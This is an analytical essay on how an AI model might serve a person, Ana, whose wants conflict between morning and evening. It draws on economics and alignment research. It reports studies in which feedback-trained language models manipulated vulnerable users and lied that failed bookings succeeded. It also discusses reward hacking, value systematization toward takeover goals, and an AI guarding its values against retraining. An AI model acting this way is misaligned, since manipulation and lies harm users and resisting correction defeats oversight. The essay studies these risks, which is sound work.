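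Some economists have turned purification into a calculation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's contradictory answers to a survey about medical risks. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting a psychological model to these answers. The model allows for how people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes these distortions from the model and acts on what remains.

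Infante and colleagues object that the method assumes an inner rational agent. The assumption is that each of us contains a flawless reasoner with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology distorts its decisions. Economists who rely on this assumption don't explain how the inner agent forms its preferences or why those preferences would be consistent.

"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" tests the idea with an imaginary customer, Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but otherwise unchanged. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he still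 feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no mistake in reasoning if he takes it. So an economist could remove all of Joe's errors and find that his choice still depends on the display.

If we insist that a truly rational person must rank the cake and the fruit, SuperReasoner has to make up a ranking, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, faced a similar problem. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own theory rules out holding both preferences. Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, and noticed that in each pair the two gambles differed on only 11 tickets, and in the same way. This gave him a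 reason to choose the same way in both pairs, but his theory allowed either choice, so he had to decide by reflection which preference to give up.

Ana makes her morning request calmly and in advance, but it isn't necessarily her purified preference, because the morning has its own influences on what she asks for. In a field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Fullness after lunch may have distorted choices just as easily as hunger in the late afternoon. Infante and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar was the more rational choice.

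They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying extra for identical electricity. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit as having two competing systems. Ana's daily request resembles that case more than it resembles Joe's, so their critique is weaker against an assistant that sides with her morning self. But the assistant would still need to show that her evening request is a mistake. A parent who limits a toddler's chocolate may be acting in the child's interest, but the child really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it.

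Infante and colleagues had treated the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a defender of purification, but *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), part of a later exchange with him, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly a matter of whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the implausible psychology but doesn't help much with the cake, because "always" and "never" are each consistent.

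### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid hidden preferences altogether and rely only on choices. They describe a choice by its set of options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to their welfare. The order of a menu is one example, and the time of the decision is another. They then define a relation P*:

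x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

For Bernheim and Rangel, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition and whatever other options are present. If she unambiguously chooses neither over the other, they leave the two unranked.

An economist could remove the contradiction in Ana's choices by treating "cake chosen at eight" and "cake chosen at breakfast" as different things. But then her choices would be useless to anyone acting for her. When the assistant decides, the options become "cake chosen by the assistant" and "no cake chosen by the assistant", and Ana has never chosen between those. Bernheim and Rangel therefore count the time of choice as an ancillary condition and accept the conflict.

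For Ana, P* doesn't rank either cake or no cake above the other. It can't rank any two values of x either, because the morning system always favours the lower share and the evening system the higher one. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice, since it is made at a distance from temptation. Others would trust the later one, since people only properly appreciate a reward when it is in front of them. We can't tell from her choices which group is right.

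P* still has useful properties. It never forms a cycle, so nobody can turn an adviser who follows it into a money pump. The student with the two bets ranked the safe bet above the long shot, the long shot above 500 points, and 500 points above the safe bet. If he is offered all three at once, he has to pass up an option he ranked above the one he takes. P* therefore drops that ranking, which breaks the cycle.

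Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rank more pairs without sometimes ruling out an option that the person would choose. So any rule the assistant uses to rank cake against no cake must go against one of Ana's requests.

But P* often gives little guidance. If Ana always takes fresh cake over stale cake, the assistant knows to throw the stale cake away. But she picks tea over coffee only nine times out of ten, and a single choice of coffee removes the ranking unless the assistant can attribute it to something like cold weather and treat tea on a cold day as a different option. Bernheim and Rangel allow an adviser to exclude some choices first, such as those made when someone has confused or manipulated the person. If the assistant excludes the evening choices as confused, then x = 0, but the judgement that they were confused comes from the assistant and not from P*.

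### How the cake makes her feel

If Ana's choices conflict, the assistant could ignore them and look at her experiences. Some economists distinguish decision utility, which explains what people choose, from experienced utility, which measures how good or bad their lives feel. The assistant would compare her pleasure at eight with her discomfort the next day and pick whichever evening leaves her feeling better overall. If the 3 and the 5 measured these feelings, the total would be 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x, which is highest when x = 0.

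It isn't clear that anyone can measure this total reliably. Most data on happiness come from people's own reports, and Infante and colleagues point out that these depend on context too. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, the weight they give to each part depends on what they are thinking about at the time. She would think of the regret if asked about cake at breakfast, and of the pleasure if asked at eight. Bernheim writes that measures of well-being based on choices and measures based on reported feelings both face serious conceptual difficulties.

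Even a perfect measurement of people's feelings would leave out part of what they want, since they care about other things too. Ana might want to keep her morning resolution because she made it, even if breaking it would feel slightly better overall. Bernheim and Rangel add that once an economist's analysis no longer has to fit people's choices, the economist is free to invent an experienced utility function that conflicts with what people do.

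### A bargain between morning and evening

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more general difficulty that he calls the self-unalignment problem. If parts of a person want different things, the person isn't aligned with themselves, so the usual picture of alignment, in which an AI does what the person wants, gives the AI no single target. One response is to treat the parts as parties to a negotiation and let the AI carry out the deal.

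Maximising the sum of their gains gives x = 0, as before, but only if a unit of gain means the same for both systems. If someone rescales the evening system's gain to 6x, the total becomes 5 + x and the answer changes to cake every evening. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that avoids this problem, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximises the *product* of their gains. Each gain is measured from a fallback, which is what that party would get without a deal. If both fallbacks are zero, the product is 3x × 5(1 − x) = 15x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. Ana then gets cake every other evening, which gives the evening system 1.5 and the morning system 2.5.

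Small changes in the assumptions affect the two rules differently:

| Assumption | Cake share that maximises the sum | Cake share under the Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 3x and 5(1 − x), fallbacks of zero | 0 | 1/2 |
| The evening system's gain is 6x | 1 | 1/2 |
| The morning system's gain is 500(1 − x) | 0 | 1/2 |
| The craving comes from two systems, each gaining 1.5x | 0 | 2/3 |
| Without a deal, the evening system gets 1.5 and the morning system gets 1 | 0 | 0.65 |

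The Nash bargain doesn't need a common scale, which is an advantage because nobody knows how to measure a craving and a plan on the same scale. But its result doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If Ana developed diabetes and the morning system's gain rose from 5 to 500, the bargain would still give her cake every other evening.

It also depends on how the assistant counts the systems. If the craving comes from two systems, hunger and a sweet tooth, that both push Ana toward cake for different reasons, the product becomes proportional to x²(1 − x) and she gets cake on two evenings out of three. The experiments on habit and planning are not nearly precise enough to settle the count.

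The fallback is the most troublesome part. Setting it to zero for both systems describes an outcome that no value of x can produce, because the morning system gets its full 5 when there is no cake. In practice, the fallback is whatever happens if the assistant doesn't intervene. If Ana would then buy the cake herself every evening, the evening system has nothing to gain from a compromise and x = 1. If the assistant has already locked the cupboard, the morning system has nothing to gain and x = 0, so an assistant that can do this can decide the result before the bargaining starts.

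Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that dividing a person into slices and combining the slices' preferences ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. Ana has one body and one life, and she has never, at any time of day, asked for cake every other evening.

### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to follow the norms appropriate to its role rather than to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant should therefore aim at the ideal of a good assistant, and treat a person's preferences as evidence about how to help them.

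They suggest that an ideal assistant might avoid assuming that it knows what a person wants, or that what the person wants in one setting carries over to another. It would recognise that some choices are hard, and help the person choose without pretending to know which option is better. It would understand that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and leave those values room to change without manipulating them. It would also consider other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

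This may be closer to what trainers already do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that labellers are usually asked whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. If training works as they describe, the assistant may have learned to value being a good assistant, and "what Ana wants" may only have been one of the things it considered. That value should be less affected by discoveries that people's preferences are inconsistent, because people have long known how to be good friends and good nurses to someone who keeps changing their mind.

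The weakness of this ideal is that it doesn't settle whether Ana should get the cake. One good assistant might remind her of her morning request and then bring the cake if she still wants it. Another might hold her to the request, because she asked for exactly that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they have no definitive list of norms and that everyone with a stake should negotiate them. Sugden has tried something similar in economics. Collins's *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* describes his attempt to replace utilitarianism as the subject's moral basis with contractarianism, which looks to what people could agree on. Both proposals replace the question of what one person wants with the question of what many people would accept. That is a sensible way to write rules for assistants, but Ana could fairly complain that her own wants have become secondary.

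Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is one set of norms that already exists in writing. It describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and it is used in training them. It lists five things for Claude to consider when helping someone. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person is asking for, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the deeper aims behind the request, such as getting the whole program to work when the person has asked about one bug. Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as not switching to another programming language. The other two are the person's autonomy, meaning their right to decide about their own life, and their wellbeing, including in the long term.

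The items on this list range from the words of a request to the person's whole life. Anthropic doesn't rank them and asks Claude to balance them. At eight o'clock, Ana's immediate desire is the cake. Her final goal is probably to eat less cake, which may also be better for her wellbeing. Respecting her autonomy is a reason to honor both requests, since each is a decision about her own life.

The document also says that Claude should avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, and should treat someone who has said they want to improve their own skills differently from someone who just wants the code. In her morning request, Ana similarly tells Claude what she is trying to do. But Claude also shouldn't assume too much about what a person "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Ana's answer will depend on when Claude asks.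 She will say cake at eight, but at breakfast she will tell Claude to ignore the evening request. Anthropic leaves the balance to Claude's judgement, so two models could learn from the same text and treat Ana differently without either clearly departing from it.

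## What happens if the agent keeps its crude concept?

An assistant that keeps its crude concept uses the better model to predict what Ana will do and feel, but still uses the old concept to choose its actions. At breakfast it forecasts that she will pass the bakery at six, crave cake at eight and regret it when she wakes up. It then compares plans by how strongly each forecast matches the concept of "Ana gets what she wants" that it learned in training, and favours the plans that match most strongly.

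De Blanc's method would first look for a systematic match between the old and new models, but this assistant skips that step and uses whatever response the old concept gives, even if the response makes no sense.

Designers might even want the agent to keep its crude concept. In an online discussion of ontological crises, one commenter asked whether designers could permanently anchor an agent to its original ontology. The agent could build whatever models it needed, but it could assign value only with the concepts it started with. The commenter thought people already work this way.

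### How people get by

Wei Dai had described people in much the same way. Dai thinks people keep their everyday ontology and values, and add a few rules that use physics when it improves a prediction. For example, a nurse uses pharmacology to predict how long a painkiller will last, but she still cares about the patient's pain in the ordinary sense. To accept modern physics fully, people would have to rebuild their picture of the world from physics and translate everything they care about into it, and we have little idea how to do that. Dai called people's approach "rather clever" because they never have to decide exactly which movements of particles are pain, or which ones are themselves.

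One of Dai's readers correctly remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat. But the fact that people absorbed physics easily is only weak evidence that an assistant could absorb psychology the same way, because an apple made of atoms is still one object, while psychology seems to split Ana's want for cake into a plan and a craving.

People's treatment of each other is a closer comparison. A psychologist who studies preference reversals presumably still asks guests what they would like to drink. But people also make exceptions, such as ignoring a drunk friend who says he wants to drive home. Unlike the nurse's knowledge of pharmacology, this exception changes what they do for him as well as what they predict. If the assistant adds the exception "ignore requests for cake after eight", it has sided with Ana's morning plan. Enough exceptions like this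 would gradually turn the crude concept into a successor concept.

### Keys and cake

Turner gives a reason to think a crude concept might be good enough. He describes someone who values candy because of thousands of small learned rules, such as grabbing candy on sight, planning to get some when hungry, or salivating at the word. If one of these rules disappears, or starts to apply at a different level of hunger, the person still values candy. But if "flower" replaced "candy" in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. So the concept has to stay roughly right, but nobody has to define it, and two people with slightly different concepts of candy can both value candy.

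A small example shows how far this goes for Ana. Suppose the assistant's concept of what she wants responds to three cues, which almost always went together in training. The outcome fits her current request, she smiles, and she is still glad the next morning. Give the cues positive weights a, b and c, and let the concept's response be the sum of the weights of the cues that are present:

| Outcome | Fits her current request | She smiles | Glad next morning | Response |
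|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant finds her keys | yes | yes | yes | a + b + c |
| It doesn't find her keys | no | no | no | 0 |
| It serves cake at eight | yes | yes | no | a + b |
| It withholds cake at eight | no | no | yes | c |

Finding the keys scores highest whatever the weights are, so it does no harm if training got the weights slightly wrong. A better model of psychology only helps, for instance by predicting that Ana leaves her keys in her other coat when it rains. Turner's claim holds for wants like this, which probably make up most of what Ana asks for in a day.

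The answer for the cake depends on whether a + b is larger than c. Ordinary training days don't settle this, because any weights with the same total produce the same responses on them. Two assistants with identical records could therefore treat Ana differently at eight. Both would be steering towards typical cases of her getting what she wants, but neither serving nor withholding the cake is a typical case.

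### Making the hard case easy

Other plans would produce the full response of a + b + c, such as getting Ana to ask for an apple that she will enjoy and not regret, or getting her to stop regretting cake. So an assistant that steers towards typical cases has a reason to make Ana a typical case, and it can use its better model of her to work out how.

The assistant can choose the context by suggesting a way home that avoids the bakery or by putting the cake on the counter. It can ask her to pick an option or to name a price, whichever gets the answer it prefers, and it can choose whether to ask at breakfast or at eight. It can also change what she wants, perhaps by telling her every evening that feeling guilty about food is unhealthy.

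Some of this is ordinary kindness, like hiding the biscuits for a friend on a diet. But the crude concept gives the assistant no way to tell kindness from manipulation. In its old ontology, Ana already had a want and asking her revealed it, so the assistant couldn't represent a question that creates the want. This mattered less while the assistant knew little psychology, because it could have found such a question only by trial and error. The danger grows as its predictions improve while its concept stays the same.

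### Preferences that the assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and their opening example is close to Ana's. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

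The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. The model's transition function becomes:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the person's cognitive state. The reward function R_θ also depends on θ, so the same person may score the same event differently when their cognitive state changes.

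In this model, a system influences someone if their θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Ana's daily change of mind doesn't count, because it would happen anyway. The system does influence her if it leaves cake on the counter and this brings on a craving she wouldn't otherwise have had.

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. If we add up the scores Bob gives at the time, three exposures total +100, and the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the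 system could satisfy the changed person better on average than the unchanged one, and it plans far enough ahead, its best policy is to make the change.

The assistant's crude concept may work like the scoring in Bob's case. If it responds to whatever Ana wants at the moment a predicted scene takes place, it counts a future Ana who has lost her guilt as satisfied. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count, and each has a cost:

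| Rule | Preferences that judge the plan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment judge that moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Their preferences at the end judge everything | Any influence is acceptable if they approve in the end |
| Initial reward | Their preferences at the start judge everything | The system holds them to wants they may have outgrown |
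| Natural shifts reward | The preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on those preferences, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their preferences at each moment, provided the system leaves the development of those preferences unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Their present preferences judge the next step alone | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system plans poorly |
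| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could reach must rate the plan at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Even if a system judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences to prevent tampering, it can still change what the person wants and then ignore the change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after the experience has made him hate being a poet.

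Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, also requires that no other qualifying plan do better by one set of preferences without doing worse by another. It would let Ana's assistant find her keys, since she welcomes that at any hour. But if she would eat cake on half her evenings without the assistant's involvement, the assistant can't change how often she eats it, because her morning preferences favor less cake and her evening preferences favor more.

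These toy examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. However, Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, so better information about Ana wouldn't remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to help friends who change, people manage to do it.

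### Judging a plan by present values

Turner responds to worries about agents that exploit flaws in their own goals by imagining a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about whether she would judge that he is working hard. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, so her judgement has to withstand every plan he can think of. The first child has no reason to fool her, because that wouldn't get any work done.

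Similarly, an AI that values diamonds uses its present values to judge each plan. If it considers tricking itself into seeing diamonds everywhere, it predicts that the plan would produce few diamonds and rejects it. Turner also uses this argument to answer a statistical problem called the optimizer's curse. An agent that picks the highest-rated of many plans tends to pick one it has overrated, and more so as it compares more plans. Turner accepts that his AI would sometimes make this mistake, but argues that it would have no motive to search for plans that fool it and a good reason to avoid them.

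The reply deals well with some of the assistant's temptations. If the assistant values Ana getting what she wants, it achieves nothing by falsely claiming to have paid her rent, because she wanted it to pay the rent.

It doesn't handle soothing her guilt as well. A fake diamond stays fake however many people it fools, but once the assistant has persuaded Ana, she really wants the cake. If the assistant's concept responds to what she wants at the time of the predicted scene, it can judge the plan by its present values and approve without fooling itself. One of Turner's critics raised a related problem. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from its programmers', a plan they would call an exploit may seem to the AI like a clever way to make diamonds.

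The reply works better if the concept responds to what Ana wants *when the assistant makes the plan*. At breakfast, the assistant would then refuse to undermine her resolution, because she doesn't want it undermined, but it could work against her later craving. If it plans at eight, she may be glad to hear that her guilt is silly. Ana can therefore authorise the assistant in either mood to change the other. This version reliably protects her only against things she rejects at any hour, perhaps including lies and hidden drugs.

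Trainers could try to close the gap with more contrast cases. If they penalise the assistant for satisfying wants it has manipulated people into having, its concept might gain another cue for how a want came about. A manufactured want would then no longer count as typical. But the trainers would have to decide which influences to penalise, including whether to penalise leaving fruit on the counter.

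### Engagement as a crude concept

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, already combine good predictions with a crude measure of what people want. Many treat engagement with a post as a sign that someone wants to see it. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engineers chose engagement as the objective, so it isn't a value that formed around a learned concept, but the algorithm still shows what can happen when a system's predictions get much better than its measure of what people want.

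People who regret the time they spend on these platforms often blame the companies' pursuit of profit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, set profit aside and imagine a platform whose operators want only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Their example is a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, which would be fine if it had held salad, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

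In their model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. While it does, an item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. Separately, each item hooks system 1 with probability p, and the user then goes on to the next item whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net benefit to system 2, S, are:

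E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested. The second covers the time after it has had enough, when system 1 keeps the user there at a cost of W per item. If the total benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
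|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that sees a user consume ten items per visit can't tell from that whether the user is getting a benefit of 10 or nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how moreish its content is, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform makes the content any more moreish, engagement drops to zero without warning, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes the app. But if more moreish content is also better, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

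The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, which for Ana probably means giving priority to her morning plan. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour alone can't justify such an assumption.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

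Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. This suggests that engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted from tweets in general, but not from political tweets. The differences in ratings are small, however, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

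Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by what people said they wanted, picking the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest out of about twenty. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But they were less hostile mostly because they left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked half of them.

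The audit shows that the algorithm selected content people didn't say they wanted, but not that it changed what they wanted. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking didn't significantly affect users' hostility towards the other party.

### Chatbots that learn to please

A chatbot has more ways than a feed to change what a user wants, because it can talk to the user about it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

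In one setting, simulated users asked the model whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave the model better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since few people give better ratings after harming themselves. But in a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

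The experiment involved no real users, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried larger models, which behaved similarly, but even these had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment also doesn't show what the models valued. Rewarding approval may have produced something like the child who cares about his mother's judgement, in which case the models never had a crude concept of what users want.

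Even so, one of the models learned a strategy that is also available to Ana's assistant. Users asked it to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned instead to persuade users that they might not want the booking.

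## How could the value be lost, and what would hold it in place?

An assistant that keeps its crude concept still has a value, because "what Ana wants" still pushes it towards some plans and away from others. That push could fade as the assistant learns, without the assistant drawing any conclusion about it. The assistant might also abandon the value after concluding that people don't have wants at all.

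### Learning facts and learning desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future AI that learns roughly as the human brain does, and he separates two kinds of learning. The first updates the AI's model of the world from observation. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but goes on wanting the same things. The second changes what the AI wants, based on reward. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, and someone with depression may stop wanting to do things they used to enjoy.

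The assistant learns psychology through the first process, which doesn't change its desires, but this learning can still stop a desire from affecting what the assistant does. Suppose the pull of a plan is the average value of the concepts the assistant uses to think about it, weighted by how much it uses each. "Ana gets what she wants" has a value of 10, and the newly learned concepts of her morning plan and her evening craving each have a value of 0. At first the assistant thinks about the evening only in terms of what Ana wants, so a plan that satisfies her has a pull of 10. The pull falls to 3 when the new concepts get 70% of the weight, and to 0 when they get all of it, because the assistant no longer uses the old concept, even though that concept still has a value of 10.

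Byrnes worries about something like this. He describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that change as the agent learns and thinks, and he isn't sure what an AI would do when those associations no longer went together. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might drop the confused concept and build new ones, which would start out neutral and leave it indifferent, so the value would be lost.

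The value is less likely to be lost if the assistant uses the old and new concepts together for a while. When one thing regularly leads to another that an agent values, the process that updates the agent's desires usually gives the first thing some value too, as when people come to like keeping a to-do list. "Ana's plan succeeds" could pick up value from "Ana gets what she wants" in this way, which would be remapping. But the assistant has to make choices and update its desires while both concepts are in use. If it learns all its psychology in one long stretch of reading, the new concepts may have no chance to gain any value from the old ones.

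The value may also be spread over more than one concept. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value isn't one concept, one plan or one chunk of brain matter. It gives the example of a lapsed friendship, where seeing the old friend may bring a warmth that soon fades, without drawing the person back into the things the two used to do together. If the assistant's value is like this, it could survive the loss of one concept. But a test that found the old concept still activated by Ana's name wouldn't show that the value was intact.

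### Where further reward would take it

If the new concepts start out neutral, more reward could give them value, but only the ones that predict reward would gain it. For example, labellers who see only the evening would reward the AI for providing cake, so "the craving is satisfied" would gain value rather than "the plan succeeds".

According to Byrnes, the two learning processes bring an AI's desires ever closer to its reward function, including the function's mistakes. Exploiting those mistakes is called specification gaming. In his extreme example, an AI whose reward depends on human feedback kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback. Designers can try to block this process, but he says the learning algorithm tends to find a way around them, like a river flowing to the sea.

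Stopping training early might not help, since the AI may learn the bad desire first. Byrnes is fairly sure that it would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed as soon as they notice they have been misled. Similarly, the assistant immediately sees Ana's disappointment at eight o'clock but may never see her regret the next morning.

### Stronger rivals and simpler goals

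The value can also lose influence because other shards grow. In Turner's diamond story, power helps the AI with so many tasks that training keeps strengthening its power-seeking shard. Ana's assistant might develop a strong motive to finish tasks, since finished tasks usually earn reward. If its concern for what she wants has a strength of 10 and the task motive has a strength of 6, it will drop a half-finished kitchen order when she changes her mind. If the task motive grows to 14, it will complete the order. Its concern for her wants would still settle close decisions, but she might not notice that the value hadn't been entirely lost.

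The value could also be lost if the AI came to represent it as an example or special case of a simpler, broader value. Richard Ngo describes this process in *Value systematization* and considers it the most plausible way for advanced AIs to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them a reason to take over.

Suppose the assistant has learned to bring Ana what she asks for, to warn her when it can't, and to remind her of her earlier requests. All three behaviors fit the simpler goal that people's requests should match what happens. An assistant with that goal could meet it equally well by giving Ana what she asks for or by getting her to ask for less. Ana would also be only one of the billions of people whose requests the goal covered.

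In the discussion of Ngo's idea, one commenter pointed out that an agent can adopt a broad goal only as a means. Someone with influence over whole countries who cares about Alice and Bob might try to improve the world economy for their sake. He would still sacrifice the economy to save them, whereas someone whose care for them had become a special case of caring about prosperity would sacrifice them for the economy. Only a conflict between the two goals would show whether the broader one has replaced the original.

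It also isn't obvious why an agent would systematise its values at all. Another commenter noted that people often go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment. In the cake example, the assistant might look for a more general rule because following "do what she asks" means doing opposite things at breakfast and at eight. But it could also live with the inconsistency, as Ana does.

### Does reward protect the old concept?

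Turner argued that further reward would preserve the AI's diamond concept. As long as the diamond-shard guides the AI's decisions, the diamond concept is responsible for the rewards the AI earns, so the updates keep reinforcing it. More advanced and alien concepts might have led to the same decisions, but they get little reinforcement because the diamond concept already does. He called this "job security" for the concept. It is an example of gradient starvation, in which a feature that already produces the right behaviour leaves little training signal for other features to learn from.

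A small example shows how this works. Suppose the assistant can help Ana in some way or do nothing, and its probability of helping is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Here x₁ is 1 when the old concept of what people want is active and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for a rival concept, "the labeller will like this". The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each concept contributes to the decision to help. If the assistant helps and receives a reward R, the policy-gradient rule changes w₂ by an amount proportional to R(1 − p)x₂.

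On an ordinary day, both concepts are active. If the old concept already makes helping 99% likely, then 1 − p is 0.01 and the rival concept's weight hardly grows. If neither concept had any weight yet, 1 − p would be 0.5 and the rival's weight would grow fifty times as fast. So the old concept slows the growth of its rival, as Turner expected.

The protection fails when the two concepts disagree. Suppose Ana doesn't want help but the labeller will mark it as wanted anyway. Only the rival concept is active, and since it has almost no weight, p is about 0.5. If the assistant happens to help, this one mistaken reward strengthens the rival about as much as fifty ordinary ones. The protection also fails if the assistant's better model of psychology has already stopped the old concept from activating, because x₁ is then 0 on ordinary days too and the rival's weight grows at full speed.

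One commenter found Turner's argument plausible but was nervous about relying on it. The commenter worried that reward might not stop the AI from moving to ever more alien and effective concepts, and that only the AI's own wish to keep the old concept would stop it. Turner agreed that this was possible.

### An agent that guards its values

The commenter's wish refers to another part of Turner's story. The AI judges changes to itself as it judges any other plan, by the diamonds they lead to. So once it understands its own training, it rejects updates that would make it care less about diamonds. Turner imagined it testing changes on a copy of itself and setting tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values drift. Researchers call this goal preservation, and it applies to most goals, because an agent that stops caring about a goal is unlikely to achieve it.

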